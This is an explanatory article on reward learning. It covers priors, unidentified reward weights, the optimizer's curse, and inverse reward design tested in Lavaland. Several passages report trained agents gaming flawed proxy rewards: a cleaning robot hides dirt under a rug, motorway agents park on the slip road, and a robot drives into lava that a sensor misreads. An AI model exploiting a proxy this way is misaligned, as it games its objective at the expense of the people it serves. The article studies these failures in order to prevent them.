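# How Prior Assumptions Decide What an AI Values in Situations Its Designers Never Imagined

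## Rewards, priors and evidence

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies machines that infer their goals from evidence about what people want. The evidence may be a scoring rule written by a designer, a user's demonstration of a job, or a user's choice of the better of two attempts. It covers the situations the person had in mind. In other situations, the machine's behaviour depends heavily on what its makers assumed before any evidence came in. Researchers have studied this dependence in small simulated worlds, game-playing agents, language models and theoretical work. Nearly all of this research uses the same few terms, which can be explained using a household robot as an example.

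### A robot and its reward

Suppose a robot cleans the floor of a flat. The *state* at any moment is where the robot is, where the dirt is and whether the robot is carrying a load. The robot has a few *actions*, such as moving a step, picking up dirt or emptying its load into the bin. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. A *reward function* gives a number for each state, or for a sequence of states, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

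Designers often write the reward function as a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation. Suppose the features are loads of dirt delivered to the bin, minutes spent, and metres driven over the living-room rug, and the designer sets their weights to 10, −1 and 0. One load of dirt lies on the far side of the rug. Driving straight across takes 3 minutes and covers 2 metres of rug, which scores 10 − 3 − 0 = 7. Going round takes 5 minutes and scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the robot drives across.

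The typed weights are a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the function that scores outcomes as the designer would want, and nobody has written it down in full. If the owner minds wheel marks, the true weight on the rug might be −2 per metre, which would make the crossing's true value 10 − 3 − 4 = 3.

A proxy can go wrong by leaving something out, or by measuring something that usually accompanies the goal but is easier to measure. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated cleaning robot whose reward counted the floor cells that a simple sensor did not register as dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or drop a rug over it. After training on this proxy, it scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, the number of loads delivered to the bin. Osei also wrote one policy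 that always hid the dirt and one that always delivered it. Over 20 room layouts, they averaged 24.0 and 23.9 on the proxy, respectively, so the proxy gave the robot no reason to deliver dirt rather than hide it. Osei designed the room to have this flaw, so the experiment shows only that an ordinary learning algorithm will find such a flaw without a hint.

### Evidence about a reward

A robot could obey its written reward and treat the zero on rugs as final, or it could treat the zero as evidence about what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes the second approach, in which a robot interprets its written reward function in light of the situations the designer was thinking about. If the designer only ever tested the robot on bare floors, the zero is weak evidence that rugs don't matter.

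Other kinds of human behaviour can be interpreted the same way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons, written proxy rewards and pressing the off switch as choices from a set of options. The set has two options in a comparison and includes every route the person could have shown in a demonstration. The person is more likely to choose an option with a higher true reward, and the usual formula makes the probability of choosing option *c* proportional to exp(β × reward of *c*). β represents how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very large β they almost always choose the best option.

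Given a formula like that, the robot can use Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the choice. The rule needs two inputs for each candidate reward. The *prior* is the candidate's probability before any evidence. The *likelihood* is how probable the observed evidence would be if that candidate were the true reward. The robot multiplies the two for each candidate, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate after the evidence.

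Suppose the robot considers only two candidate reward functions, one with a rug weight of 0 and one with a rug weight of −2, and the prior gives the second a probability of 25%. The owner now demonstrates the job by steering the robot around the rug.

- If the rug weight is −2, going round is worth 5 and crossing is worth 3. With β at 1.1, the formula gives a 0.9 probability that the owner goes round.
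- If the rug weight is 0, going round is still worth 5 but crossing is worth 7, and the probability that the owner goes round is only 0.1.

The products are 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, which add up to 0.3. Dividing, 0.225 / 0.3 = 0.75, so one demonstration raises the probability that the rug matters from 25% to 75%.

The 25% and the β are assumptions that did not come from the demonstration. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors and leave the choice to whoever knows the task. A flat prior suits complete ignorance. A prior concentrated around zero suits tasks where most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both extremes suits tasks with a few goals and many states to avoid. The likelihood is also an assumption about how people act. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already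 closed. A system that assumes people know all the relevant facts will conclude that this person wanted a walk.

Evidence changes the posterior only if it is more likely under one candidate than another. If the owner's flat had no rug, every demonstration would be equally probable under both candidates, so the 25% would not change. The next section proves the general case.

### Planning with a posterior

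The robot now has probabilities over rewards and must pick a route. *Expected-value planning* picks the plan with the highest average reward across the candidates, weighting each candidate by its probability. *Worst-case planning*, also called maximin, finds the lowest reward each plan could get under any candidate and picks the plan for which that reward is highest.

Before the demonstration, these two rules lead to different choices. Crossing the rug has an expected reward of 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 7 = 6, which is more than the 5 for going round, so the expected-value planner crosses. The worst-case planner goes round because crossing could earn only 3. After the demonstration, the expected reward of crossing drops to 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4, and both planners go round.

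A shortcut to the same 4 is to average the rug weight first. Its average under the posterior is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 0 = −1.5. With that weight in the reward function, crossing scores 10 − 3 − (1.5 × 2) = 4. This always works for weighted sums, because the average of (weight × feature) is (average weight) × feature.

Ramachandran and Amir proved the general version. How often a fixed policy brings the robot to each state depends on the policy and the world, not on the reward. The policy's value is therefore a weighted sum of the states' rewards, with the same weights for every candidate reward, and its average value over many candidate rewards equals its value under the average reward. So if the robot learns nothing more about the reward while it acts, the policy with the highest expected value is the best policy for the posterior's average reward.

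The result simplifies computation, but it also means that the spread of the posterior has no effect on what an expected-value planner does. A planner with a 75% probability on a rug weight of −2 behaves the same as one that is certain of −1.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues said they used a form of worst-case planning instead because averaging would have discarded the uncertainty they had worked to compute. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) likewise warn that completely ignoring risk can produce overly aggressive and unsafe policies. They describe the worst-case approach as planning against an adversary who chooses the reward.

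### How a robot ends up somewhere unfamiliar

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in which people designed or trained a system and those in which it operates. Suppose the designer worked in flats where every small object on the floor was dirt, but the robot goes to a household where someone drops a hearing aid. The reward function still gives 10 points for putting the hearing aid in the bin, just as it would for a ball of fluff.

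A robot can also cause the shift itself, and a more capable robot is more likely to. A weak planner compares a few routes across the floor, all similar to what the designer saw in testing. A strong planner compares thousands of plans, including one where the robot tips a plant pot onto the floor and carries the soil to the bin for 10 points a load.

Searching more plans also has a statistical drawback, which *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described for business decisions. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 on average, and whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. This happens because choosing the highest estimate tends to select the option whose value was most overestimated. The expected disappointment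 rises to about 2.5 with a hundred such options and about 3.2 with a thousand.

The effect shrinks when some options really are better than others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 correction raised their figure for the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart.

For a robot in a strange situation, the size of the errors in its estimates matters even more than the number of plans it considers. Suppose its estimates are typically off by 0.1 for ninety familiar plans and by 1 for ten unfamiliar ones, and every plan is truly worth zero. An unfamiliar plan will get the highest score about 99 times in 100. Choosing the highest-scoring plan therefore tends to favor plans whose scores are unreliable, and those are mostly plans the evidence did not cover.

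Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large this effect can get with realistic data. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities, designing the simulation so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The standard method is to fit a model to past placements, optimize against it, and then use a model to estimate the benefit. This produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. Good accuracy on past data did not prevent the error, because a model's errors can be small on past placements and large on the different placements the optimized rule makes.

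Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which starts from a prior about how much the options are worth and pulls each estimate towards it, with noisier estimates pulled harder. If the prior is centred on zero and true values typically vary about as much as the errors do, an estimate of 0.85 should come down to about 0.43. This removes the disappointment on average, as long as the prior describes the options fairly well. For a plan unlike anything in the evidence, the prior is almost the only basis for an estimate.

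Trained agents show the pattern too, though unevenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and used them to train agents of increasing power, meaning the range of policies an agent could effectively search. In a task about merging onto a motorway, the true reward included short journey times, but the proxy used average speed instead. Agents with small neural networks merged normally. Larger ones parked on the slip road, which kept the main traffic moving fast but left their own passengers stuck. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more powerful, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly at a threshold. But in a video game where the proxy rewarded staying alive and not shooting, the proxy had no flaw worth exploiting, so larger agents mostly flew better and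 the true score rose with the proxy.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information about the true reward a proxy must carry to be safe. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent planner with a random reward function will rearrange the world into whatever scores highest. A proxy that carries some information about the true reward falls between these cases. To make it safe, the designer must in effect supply a list of acceptable outcomes long enough that at least one is achievable. If any given outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the information required grows a millionfold.

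The theorem concerns a reward that scores only outcomes, that the designer fixes in advance, and that the agent optimizes fully. It also assumes that the true value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This assumption is a pessimistic prior, because it rules out learning from similar cases. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting outcomes fall into clusters that share a value, and argue that the requirement probably still could not be met. The two alternatives they see are to limit how hard the agent optimizes or to keep correcting the reward while the agent works.

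The worry is that a capable system will often encounter situations its evidence does not cover, partly because its own planning takes it there. Its prior will then determine what it values, and whoever set that prior may never have thought about those situations.

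## A worked example of a prior the evidence never changes

A delivery robot carries parcels between the buildings of a university. Its reward function gives 1 point for every minute saved, then adds one weight for each metre of mud crossed and another for each metre of ice. The designers trained it in a mild autumn, when the grounds had plenty of mud and no ice. In January the pond freezes. Driving across it would save 5 minutes and take the robot over 10 metres of ice.

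Suppose the robot considers only two values for the ice weight, 0 if ice is harmless and −10 per metre if ice is harmful (the robot may fall through with the parcels). The shortcut gains 5 points in both cases but also loses 100 if the ice is harmful. Going round scores 0.

- With a 10% prior probability of harm, the shortcut has an expected value of 5 − 0.10 × 100 = −5, so the robot goes round.
- With a 4% prior probability of harm, the expected value is 5 − 0.04 × 100 = +1, so the robot crosses.

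The robot crosses the ice if its prior probability that the ice is harmful is below 5%, and avoids it if that probability is above 5%. Crossing harmful ice leaves the robot with −95 points, while avoiding harmless ice loses it 5 points on every trip until the thaw. Two designers who agreed about everything they saw in the autumn could easily choose priors of 4% and 10%, and their records wouldn't show which was better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar problem in their Lavaland experiments, where lava was the terrain the designer never saw.

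### A million observations of mud

Suppose we try to fix the problem with more training. A person steers the robot past patches of mud, and the robot infers the weights from the person's choices. The mud weight is either −1 or 0, with a prior probability of 50% each, whatever the ice weight is. The person goes around a patch with probability 0.9 if the mud weight is −1 and 0.1 if it is 0. The ice weight does not affect these probabilities, because none of the routes has ice.

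The robot with the 10% prior has four candidate rewards. After one detour, Bayes' rule gives:

| Mud weight | Ice weight | Prior | Probability of a detour | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.81 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

The probability that mud matters has risen from 50% to 90%. The probability that ice is harmful is still 10% (0.09 + 0.01). Each observation multiplies the probabilities of the harmful and harmless versions of a candidate by the same number, so the ratio between them stays at 1 to 9.

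If the person makes a million choices and 900,000 of them are detours, the odds that mud matters grow to 9 to the power of 800,000, a number with more than 760,000 digits. The probability that ice is harmful is still 10% for one robot and 4% for the other. The first goes round the pond and the second drives across it, as they would have with no training.

### The general result

The same thing happens with any number of weights and any kind of evidence. Write *m* for the weights that affect the likelihood, *u* for a weight that does not, and *D* for the data. Since *u* makes no difference to the likelihood, P(*D* | *m*, *u*) is just P(*D* | *m*), and Bayes' rule gives

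P(*m*, *u* | *D*) = P(*D* | *m*) × P(*m*) × P(*u* | *m*) / P(*D*).

Adding this up over every value of *u* removes the factor P(*u* | *m*), because those probabilities sum to 1:

P(*m* | *D*) = P(*D* | *m*) × P(*m*) / P(*D*).

Dividing the first line by the second leaves

P(*u* | *m*, *D*) = P(*u* | *m*).

However much data the robot has, the distribution of *u* given the other weights stays exactly as it was in the prior. A weight like this is called *unidentified*. If the prior also treats *u* as independent of *m*, as in the table, the overall probability of each value of *u* never changes either.

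Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, described this problem as the absence of a "Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyse a nonidentified model by supplying a proper prior, meaning one whose probabilities add up to 1, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. An improper prior, such as one that treats every number from minus infinity to infinity as equally likely, can leave an improper posterior. A robot with that prior on the ice weight would have no average weight to plan with, even after a million observations.

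Economists call a model *partially identified* when even unlimited data would only narrow some quantity down to a set of values. That set is the *identified set*, and for the ice weight it contains both 0 and −10. A Bayesian usually reports a *credible set*, a range of values that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved that in large samples, credible sets built from the most probable values leave out parts of the estimated identified set.

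The robot with the 4% prior puts 96% probability on an ice weight of 0, so its 95% credible set contains only 0. Someone who read that result next to "one million observations" would conclude that training had shown ice to be harmless. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the identified set and the conditional prior, P(*u* | *m*), alongside the credible set. The robot's documentation would then include the two possible ice weights, 0 and −10, and the fact that the 4% came from the designer.

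In an ordinary statistical problem, a poor prior matters less as data accumulate. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, an econometrics working paper, notes that this protection is missing under partial identification and proposes planning with a set of priors near the original one.

### A prior that links mud to ice

A designer could build into the prior the fact that mud and ice are both slippery. Suppose the overall probability of harmful ice is still 4%, but 7% if the mud weight is −1 and 1% if the mud weight is 0. Before training, the shortcut is worth +1, so the robot would cross. After the robot learns from the person's detours that the mud weight is −1, the probability of harm is 7%, the shortcut is worth 5 − 7 = −2, and the robot goes round.

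So evidence about mud can change what the robot does on ice, but only through the 7% and the 1%, which are conditional probabilities that no observation of mud can alter.

A link between mud and ice can also make a robot take more risks. Suppose the designer who chose 10% overall put the probability of harmful ice at 18% if mud matters and 2% if it does not. If the person drives straight through mud, the probability falls to 2%, the shortcut is now worth +3, and a robot that would have gone round the pond drives onto it. Whether this is sensible depends on what the designer thought mud and ice had in common. A person's indifference to mud is some evidence about ice if the danger was skidding, but hardly any if the only objection to mud was dirty wheels.

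When weights can take any value, designers often express the link as a correlation, ρ. Suppose both weights have bell-shaped priors of equal width. If training moves the expected mud weight by 1, the expected ice weight moves by ρ. Even when the robot knows the mud weight exactly, the spread of the ice weight is still √(1 − ρ²) of its original size, or 60% when ρ is 0.8. The robot cannot learn what ρ should be from observations of mud alone.

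The robot could instead learn the link from its training data. With twenty terrains and a measure of how slippery each one is, it could check how closely the weights follow slipperiness and extend the trend to ice. This is an improvement because the designers can see whether the trend holds across the twenty terrains, but they still have to assume that it holds for the twenty-first. That assumption can fail on thin ice, where the main danger is that the ice breaks rather than that the robot slips.

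Even when a terrain appears in training, the data may not determine its weight. If every muddy stretch was unlit, the person's detours would show the combined weight of mud and darkness, but not how much belongs to each. The value assigned to a muddy path with street lamps would then depend on the prior too.

### What demonstrations leave open

The evidence in the shortcut example has a gap because there was no ice in training. But rewards remain partly undetermined even if a demonstrator visits every state and the robot knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied it for demonstrations, and Skalse and colleagues studied it for several kinds of evidence.

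Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out the remaining freedom for a demonstrator who tends to choose better actions but sometimes chooses worse ones. A reward *r* fits the demonstrator's policy if and only if it has the form

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) − γ × (average of *V* over the states that *a* may lead to) + λ log π(*a* | *s*).

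Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action *a* in state *s*, γ is the discount on future rewards, and λ measures how random the demonstrator is. Only the last term comes from watching the demonstrator. *V* can be any number in each state, so in a world with 100 states, 100 numbers remain undetermined even after unlimited observation.

Leaving discounting aside, the *V* terms add points when the robot enters a place and subtract the same number once it is there. Suppose a reward that fits the evidence adds 3 points when the robot goes through the courtyard door and subtracts 3 points in the courtyard. The two cancel, so in the training environment this reward leads to the same behaviour as one without the *V* terms. If builders then move a wall so that the same door opens onto the car park, where no points are subtracted, the robot can gain 3 points every time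 it goes through.

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) gives a related result, under the strong assumption that an agent's changes in behaviour are exactly Bayesian updates. Behaviour then determines how much better one action is than another in a given context, but not the overall level of rewards, because adding the same constant to every reward in that context leaves behaviour unchanged. A robot might learn that people prefer gravel to mud by 3 points on wet days, but it could not infer from this whether a wet-day delivery is worth making.

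More varied evidence can remove some of this freedom. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, infer what each person in a group wants and how much they care about the others. They prove that watching the same people in different groups can determine the rewards up to a constant, provided the effects of actions differ enough between groups. They also simulated a kitchen with three cooks who work in pairs. The error in the inferred rewards was 0.225 with 1,000 demonstrations from a single pair and 0.016 with the same number spread over all three pairs, on a scale where random guessing gives an error of 1.

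But muddy days, however varied, provide no evidence about ice. Lazzati and Metelli note that rewards that fit this kind of demonstrator can take arbitrary values in states the demonstrator cannot reach. If the pond had been frozen during training and the person had steered round it, that choice would have been evidence about ice.

### Priors meant to be neutral

The arbitrary values have to come from somewhere, and Lazzati and Metelli prove that even the flat prior Ramachandran and Amir offered for complete ignorance can favour some policies over others. That prior makes every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely, so a designer might choose it to avoid favouring anything.

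The example has two rooms. In the first, the robot can stay forever or move to the second. In the second, it can choose between two activities, but it can never leave. That makes four deterministic policies, counting what the robot would do in each room. If the robot cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, only three rewards matter: the one for staying and the one for each activity. Staying is best if its reward is the highest of the three. Under a prior that is flat over rewards, the probability of that is 1/3, so the robot should move with probability 2/3, just because the second room offers more options. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, this bias disappears on average over all possible environments, but a robot has to work in a particular one.

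Lazzati and Metelli therefore designed new priors that limit how much long-run value a reward can produce, and how much worse one action can be than another, instead of limiting the reward itself. Under these priors, every deterministic policy has the same prior weight in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

An expected-value planner needs only the average of the rewards that fit, which they call the *reward centroid*. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, it has a simple formula after rescaling:

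- In a state the demonstrator visited, the demonstrated action scores 1 and every other action scores 0.
- In a state the demonstrator did not visit, every action scores 1 divided by the number of actions.

With five actions, every step in a state the demonstrator never visited scores 0.2. That is less than copying the demonstrator scores in a visited state, but more than any other action scores there. The 0.2 follows from the symmetry of the prior and doesn't depend on what the unvisited states contain.

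The new priors can also become biased when the environment changes, as Lazzati and Metelli prove with another two-state example. In the original environment, neither of the two actions in the first state moves the robot, and the prior gives them equal weight. In the new environment, one of them leads to the second state. With both of the prior's limits set to 1, their formulas give about 40% of the weight to staying and 60% to moving. A designer who wants a neutral prior therefore needs to know where the robot will work, which the designer failed to foresee in cases like the frozen pond.

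Worst-case planning needs a similar choice. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the rewards that fit the evidence have no limit on their size, every policy can have an infinite worst-case shortfall, so the rule cannot choose between them. Someone has to set a limit, and that limit affects the decision. In the shortcut example, a worst-case planner goes round if the worst candidate weight for ice is −10 per metre. If the designer had set the limit at −0.4, crossing would score at least 5 − 4 = +1, and the same planner would cross.

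Villin and Dimitrakakis centre the prior on zero, so that states with little information carry no reward of their own. They call this generally safer than assuming incentives in states nobody can reach, and it does keep a system from chasing imaginary rewards. Zero was a cautious guess in their experiments because rewards ran from 0 to 1, so no state could be worth less, but it isn't cautious where real harm is possible. For the delivery robot, an average ice weight of zero makes the shortcut worth the full 5 points, so an expected-value planner crosses.

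### When the evidence misleads

So far the robot's likelihood has been correct, and the problem has been missing evidence. A wrong model of human behaviour causes a different problem. Suppose the person does not mind mud but steers round it because an old map shows a fence there. A robot that assumes the person could have taken any route will wrongly become almost certain that mud is bad, and more certain with each further detour. The probability that ice is harmful will stay at 10% however many detours the robot sees.

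*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only bag they notice. A robot that assumes they compared it with a cheaper, fuller bag will infer that they like paying more for fewer peanuts. In simulations with several kinds of error, the typical loss was zero, and some errors helped as often as they hurt. The worst results came when the robot's list included the best option, which the person did not have, and left out other options that the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. The largest losses for the two most similar kinds of error were 1.2 and 1.6. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list, and the robot infers the opposite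 of what the person wants.

The damage a small error can do depends on where it falls. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction places the error on exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that under a condition called log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model, so better models of people give a tighter guarantee. Roughly, the condition requires that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. But this bound assumes that the data determine a unique reward, so it does not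 cover the ice weight.

*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares the standard models of behaviour. The model that assumes people act optimally is very sensitive to error, while the model that assumes they choose better options with higher probability, as in the exp(β × reward) formula, is robust to at least moderate error. None of the standard models is robust to a mistake about how heavily people discount the future or about what their actions lead to.

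A wrong model of people can sometimes be detected from the data. If the person picks a route that the robot's model had ruled out as impossible, the robot's list of options must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest falling back on a safe policy. Designers can also compare the model's predictions with new choices, but this would not help in the fence example, because a person who dislikes mud would make the same detours.

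No such check on the autumn data can work for the ice prior, because the ice weight does not affect the probability a robot assigns to that data. That probability is the sum of P(*D* | *m*) × P(*m*) over the values of *m*. The 10% robot and the 4% robot would therefore get identical scores on a fresh batch of autumn choices.

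## Inverse reward design and the Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain inverse reward design with an example in which a designer, Alice, wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her proxy reward gives points for reaching the target and scores dirt above grass. Rob's actual environment also contains lava, which Alice never considered. If Rob follows the proxy literally and the shortest route crosses the lava, Rob will drive into it.

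With inverse reward design, Rob treats the proxy as evidence instead. The authors compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, Rob can consider what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else.

### From a written reward to a posterior

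The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. To apply this, Rob plans a route on the training map using Alice's proxy and adds up the features along the way. Call these totals φ̃. (The model averages over several routes if they are about equally good.) If the true weights are *w*, the probability that Alice writes this proxy is proportional to

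exp(β × *w*·φ̃).

Here *w*·φ̃ is the route's true reward, the sum of each weight times its feature total. As before, β represents how reliable the person is, which here means how good Alice is at writing proxies that work on the training map.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One crosses the lawn in 4 steps, 2 of them on grass. The other follows a dirt path in 6 steps. Alice's proxy sends Rob along the dirt path. Rob knows that each step subtracts 1 point, but not whether the extra weight on grass is −3 or 0, with a prior probability of 50% for each. To simplify the arithmetic, let β be 0.5 and assume that half of the proxies Alice could write send Rob across the lawn and the other half along the dirt path.

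- If the grass weight is −3, the dirt path is worth −6 and the lawn is worth −10. The probability that Alice writes a proxy leading to the dirt path is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) = 0.88.
- If the grass weight is 0, the dirt path is still worth −6 but the lawn is worth −4. The probability is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻²) = 0.27.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that Alice dislikes grass rises from 50% to 77%.

The top of the fraction is e⁻³ in both cases, because the dirt path has no grass on it. Everything Rob learned came from the bottom, which compares Alice's choice with what she could have achieved by writing something else. The full posterior is

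P(*w* | proxy, training map) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β × *w*·φ̃) / *Z*(*w*),

where *Z*(*w*), the normalizing constant, adds up exp(β × *w*·φ) over every proxy Alice could have written, with φ as the feature totals each one leads to. There may be infinitely many such proxies, and Rob has to solve a planning problem for each, so an exact calculation is usually impossible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

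- **Sampling.** Rob draws a limited number of proxies, plans a route for each and adds up their terms. Rob also adds a term for the candidate *w* itself, as if Alice had written it as her proxy. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests why this helps: the route planned for *w* scores highest under *w*, and the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often a fair approximation to the whole sum.
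- **Maximum entropy.** Rob adds up exp(*w*·φ) over every route on the training map and raises the total to the power β. This turns the problem into learning from demonstrations, as if Alice had demonstrated the behaviour β times. In the grass example it gives 74% instead of 77%.

### Why the weight on lava drops out

We can add a lava weight to the example, which could be −10 or 0. The training map has no lava, so the lava total is zero for every route on it. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of *Z*(*w*). The same is true in both approximations, since they use the same map.

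So the lava weight is unidentified, like the delivery robot's ice weight. If two candidates *a* and *b* differ only in their lava weight, then

P(*a* | proxy) / P(*b* | proxy) = P(*a*) / P(*b*).

This is true even if Alice typed a number for lava, because the formula only uses the behaviour that her proxy produces in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that Rob should treat two rewards as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in training. The formula gives that result only if the two rewards had equal prior probabilities.

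"Inverse Reward Design" does not specify the prior used in its experiments. It says only that the prior must give some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. One reviewer, whose report is on the website of NIPS (2017), now NeurIPS, asked what to do about the prior and expected no universal answer. The reviewer also quoted a phrase from the submitted draft, "constrained to lie on a hypercube", that is not in the final version. If this meant that the prior was flat over a box centred on zero, half of its probability would have been on rewards that penalize lava.

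The inference is still useful because it separates what Alice's proxy implies about grass from what it leaves uncertain about lava. A planner can use that difference, provided it does not reduce the uncertainty to an average.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

Rob draws several possible rewards from the posterior and plans for the worst case among them. "Inverse Reward Design" compares two versions of this rule, which can lead to different plans. Suppose a route crosses one cell of ice and one of peat, and going around them loses 6 points. Rob has drawn two rewards. One gives −5 to ice and +1 to peat, and the other gives +1 to ice and −5 to peat.

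- **Whole trajectory.** Rob scores the entire route under each reward. It gets −4 both times, which is better than −6, so Rob crosses.
- **Per step.** Rob takes the lowest score for each cell separately. The route gets −5 − 5 = −10, so Rob goes round.

The per-step rule is more pessimistic because it combines the worst parts of different rewards into one that may not be in the set. In a preliminary comparison, it was also much better at keeping Rob out of lava. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests this is because a limited sample only crudely approximates the posterior. To avoid both ice and peat, the per-step rule needs one sampled reward that penalizes ice and another that penalizes peat, while the whole-trajectory rule may need a single reward that penalizes both. If each reward has an independent 50% chance of penalizing each of ten unfamiliar terrains, an average of 1 reward in 1,024 penalizes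 all ten, and a set of 50 rewards has about a 5% chance of including one.

The planner also needs a reference point for comparing rewards, a choice that matters again when stopping is dangerous.

Even the per-step rule fails if none of the sampled rewards penalizes the hazard. If rewards that penalize lava make up 1% of the prior, 50 draws will all miss them with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The table gives this probability for other priors.

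| Prior probability that lava is harmful | All 50 samples miss it | All 300 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than 0.001% | less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.5% | less than 0.001% |
| 4% | 13% | less than 0.001% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |

With a 1% prior, Rob needs 459 samples to bring the chance of a miss below 1%. With enough samples, Rob will also avoid any terrain that has a one-in-a-million chance of being deadly, however much time crossing it would save. So the number of samples works as a second prior assumption, about how small a probability of harm should count. Hadfield-Menell relates the rule to value-at-risk, a measure of how bad an outcome is at some low percentile. With 50 samples, the worst one falls at about the 2nd percentile on average. The 2017 paper does not give the number of samples that Rob used.

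Other cautious rules depend on the prior too. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small grid where an agent can take a shortcut over a tile whose reward it does not know. When the agent plans with the average reward, it values the shortcut at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it takes the shortcut. When it plans with the average minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value drops to 2.7 and the agent takes the detour. If the uncertainty had been half as wide, the shortcut's value would have dropped only to about 5.35, and the agent would still have taken it. When there is no evidence about a tile, the prior determines how wide that uncertainty is.

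### Four tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where Rob can move in four directions. They generated random maps in which neighbouring cells tended to have the same terrain. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which Rob entered a lava cell, and compared a robot that obeyed the proxy literally with robots that used each approximation to the normalizing constant.

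| Condition | What Rob observes | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each terrain, including lava | Chosen at random |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | Chosen at random |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | A linear function fitted to 1,000 example cells |
| Classifier features | 50 numbers for each cell, which a classifier labels as grass, dirt or target | +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass |

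The side-effects condition uses the original story about Alice, in which Rob has a lava indicator but the training map gives no evidence about how to weight it.

In the reward-hacking condition, both sensors identify every terrain correctly in training. On the test map, lava reads as the target on the first sensor and as grass on the second. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Training determines what the two sensors' weights should add up to, but not how the total is divided between them. Lava is worth 1 if all the weight belongs to the first sensor, and −0.2 if it all belongs to the second. The real target is worth 1 in both cases because both sensors identify it correctly. A worst-case planner therefore goes to the real target, while a robot that takes its proxy reward literally may go to the lava if it is closer and the proxy uses only the first sensor.

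Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both of these conditions. With raw observations the results were essentially the same. With classifier features every method did much worse. The paper shows the shares as bars without printed values, on a scale up to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the other two. A NIPS reviewer asked what the error bars meant, and the published caption does not explain them.

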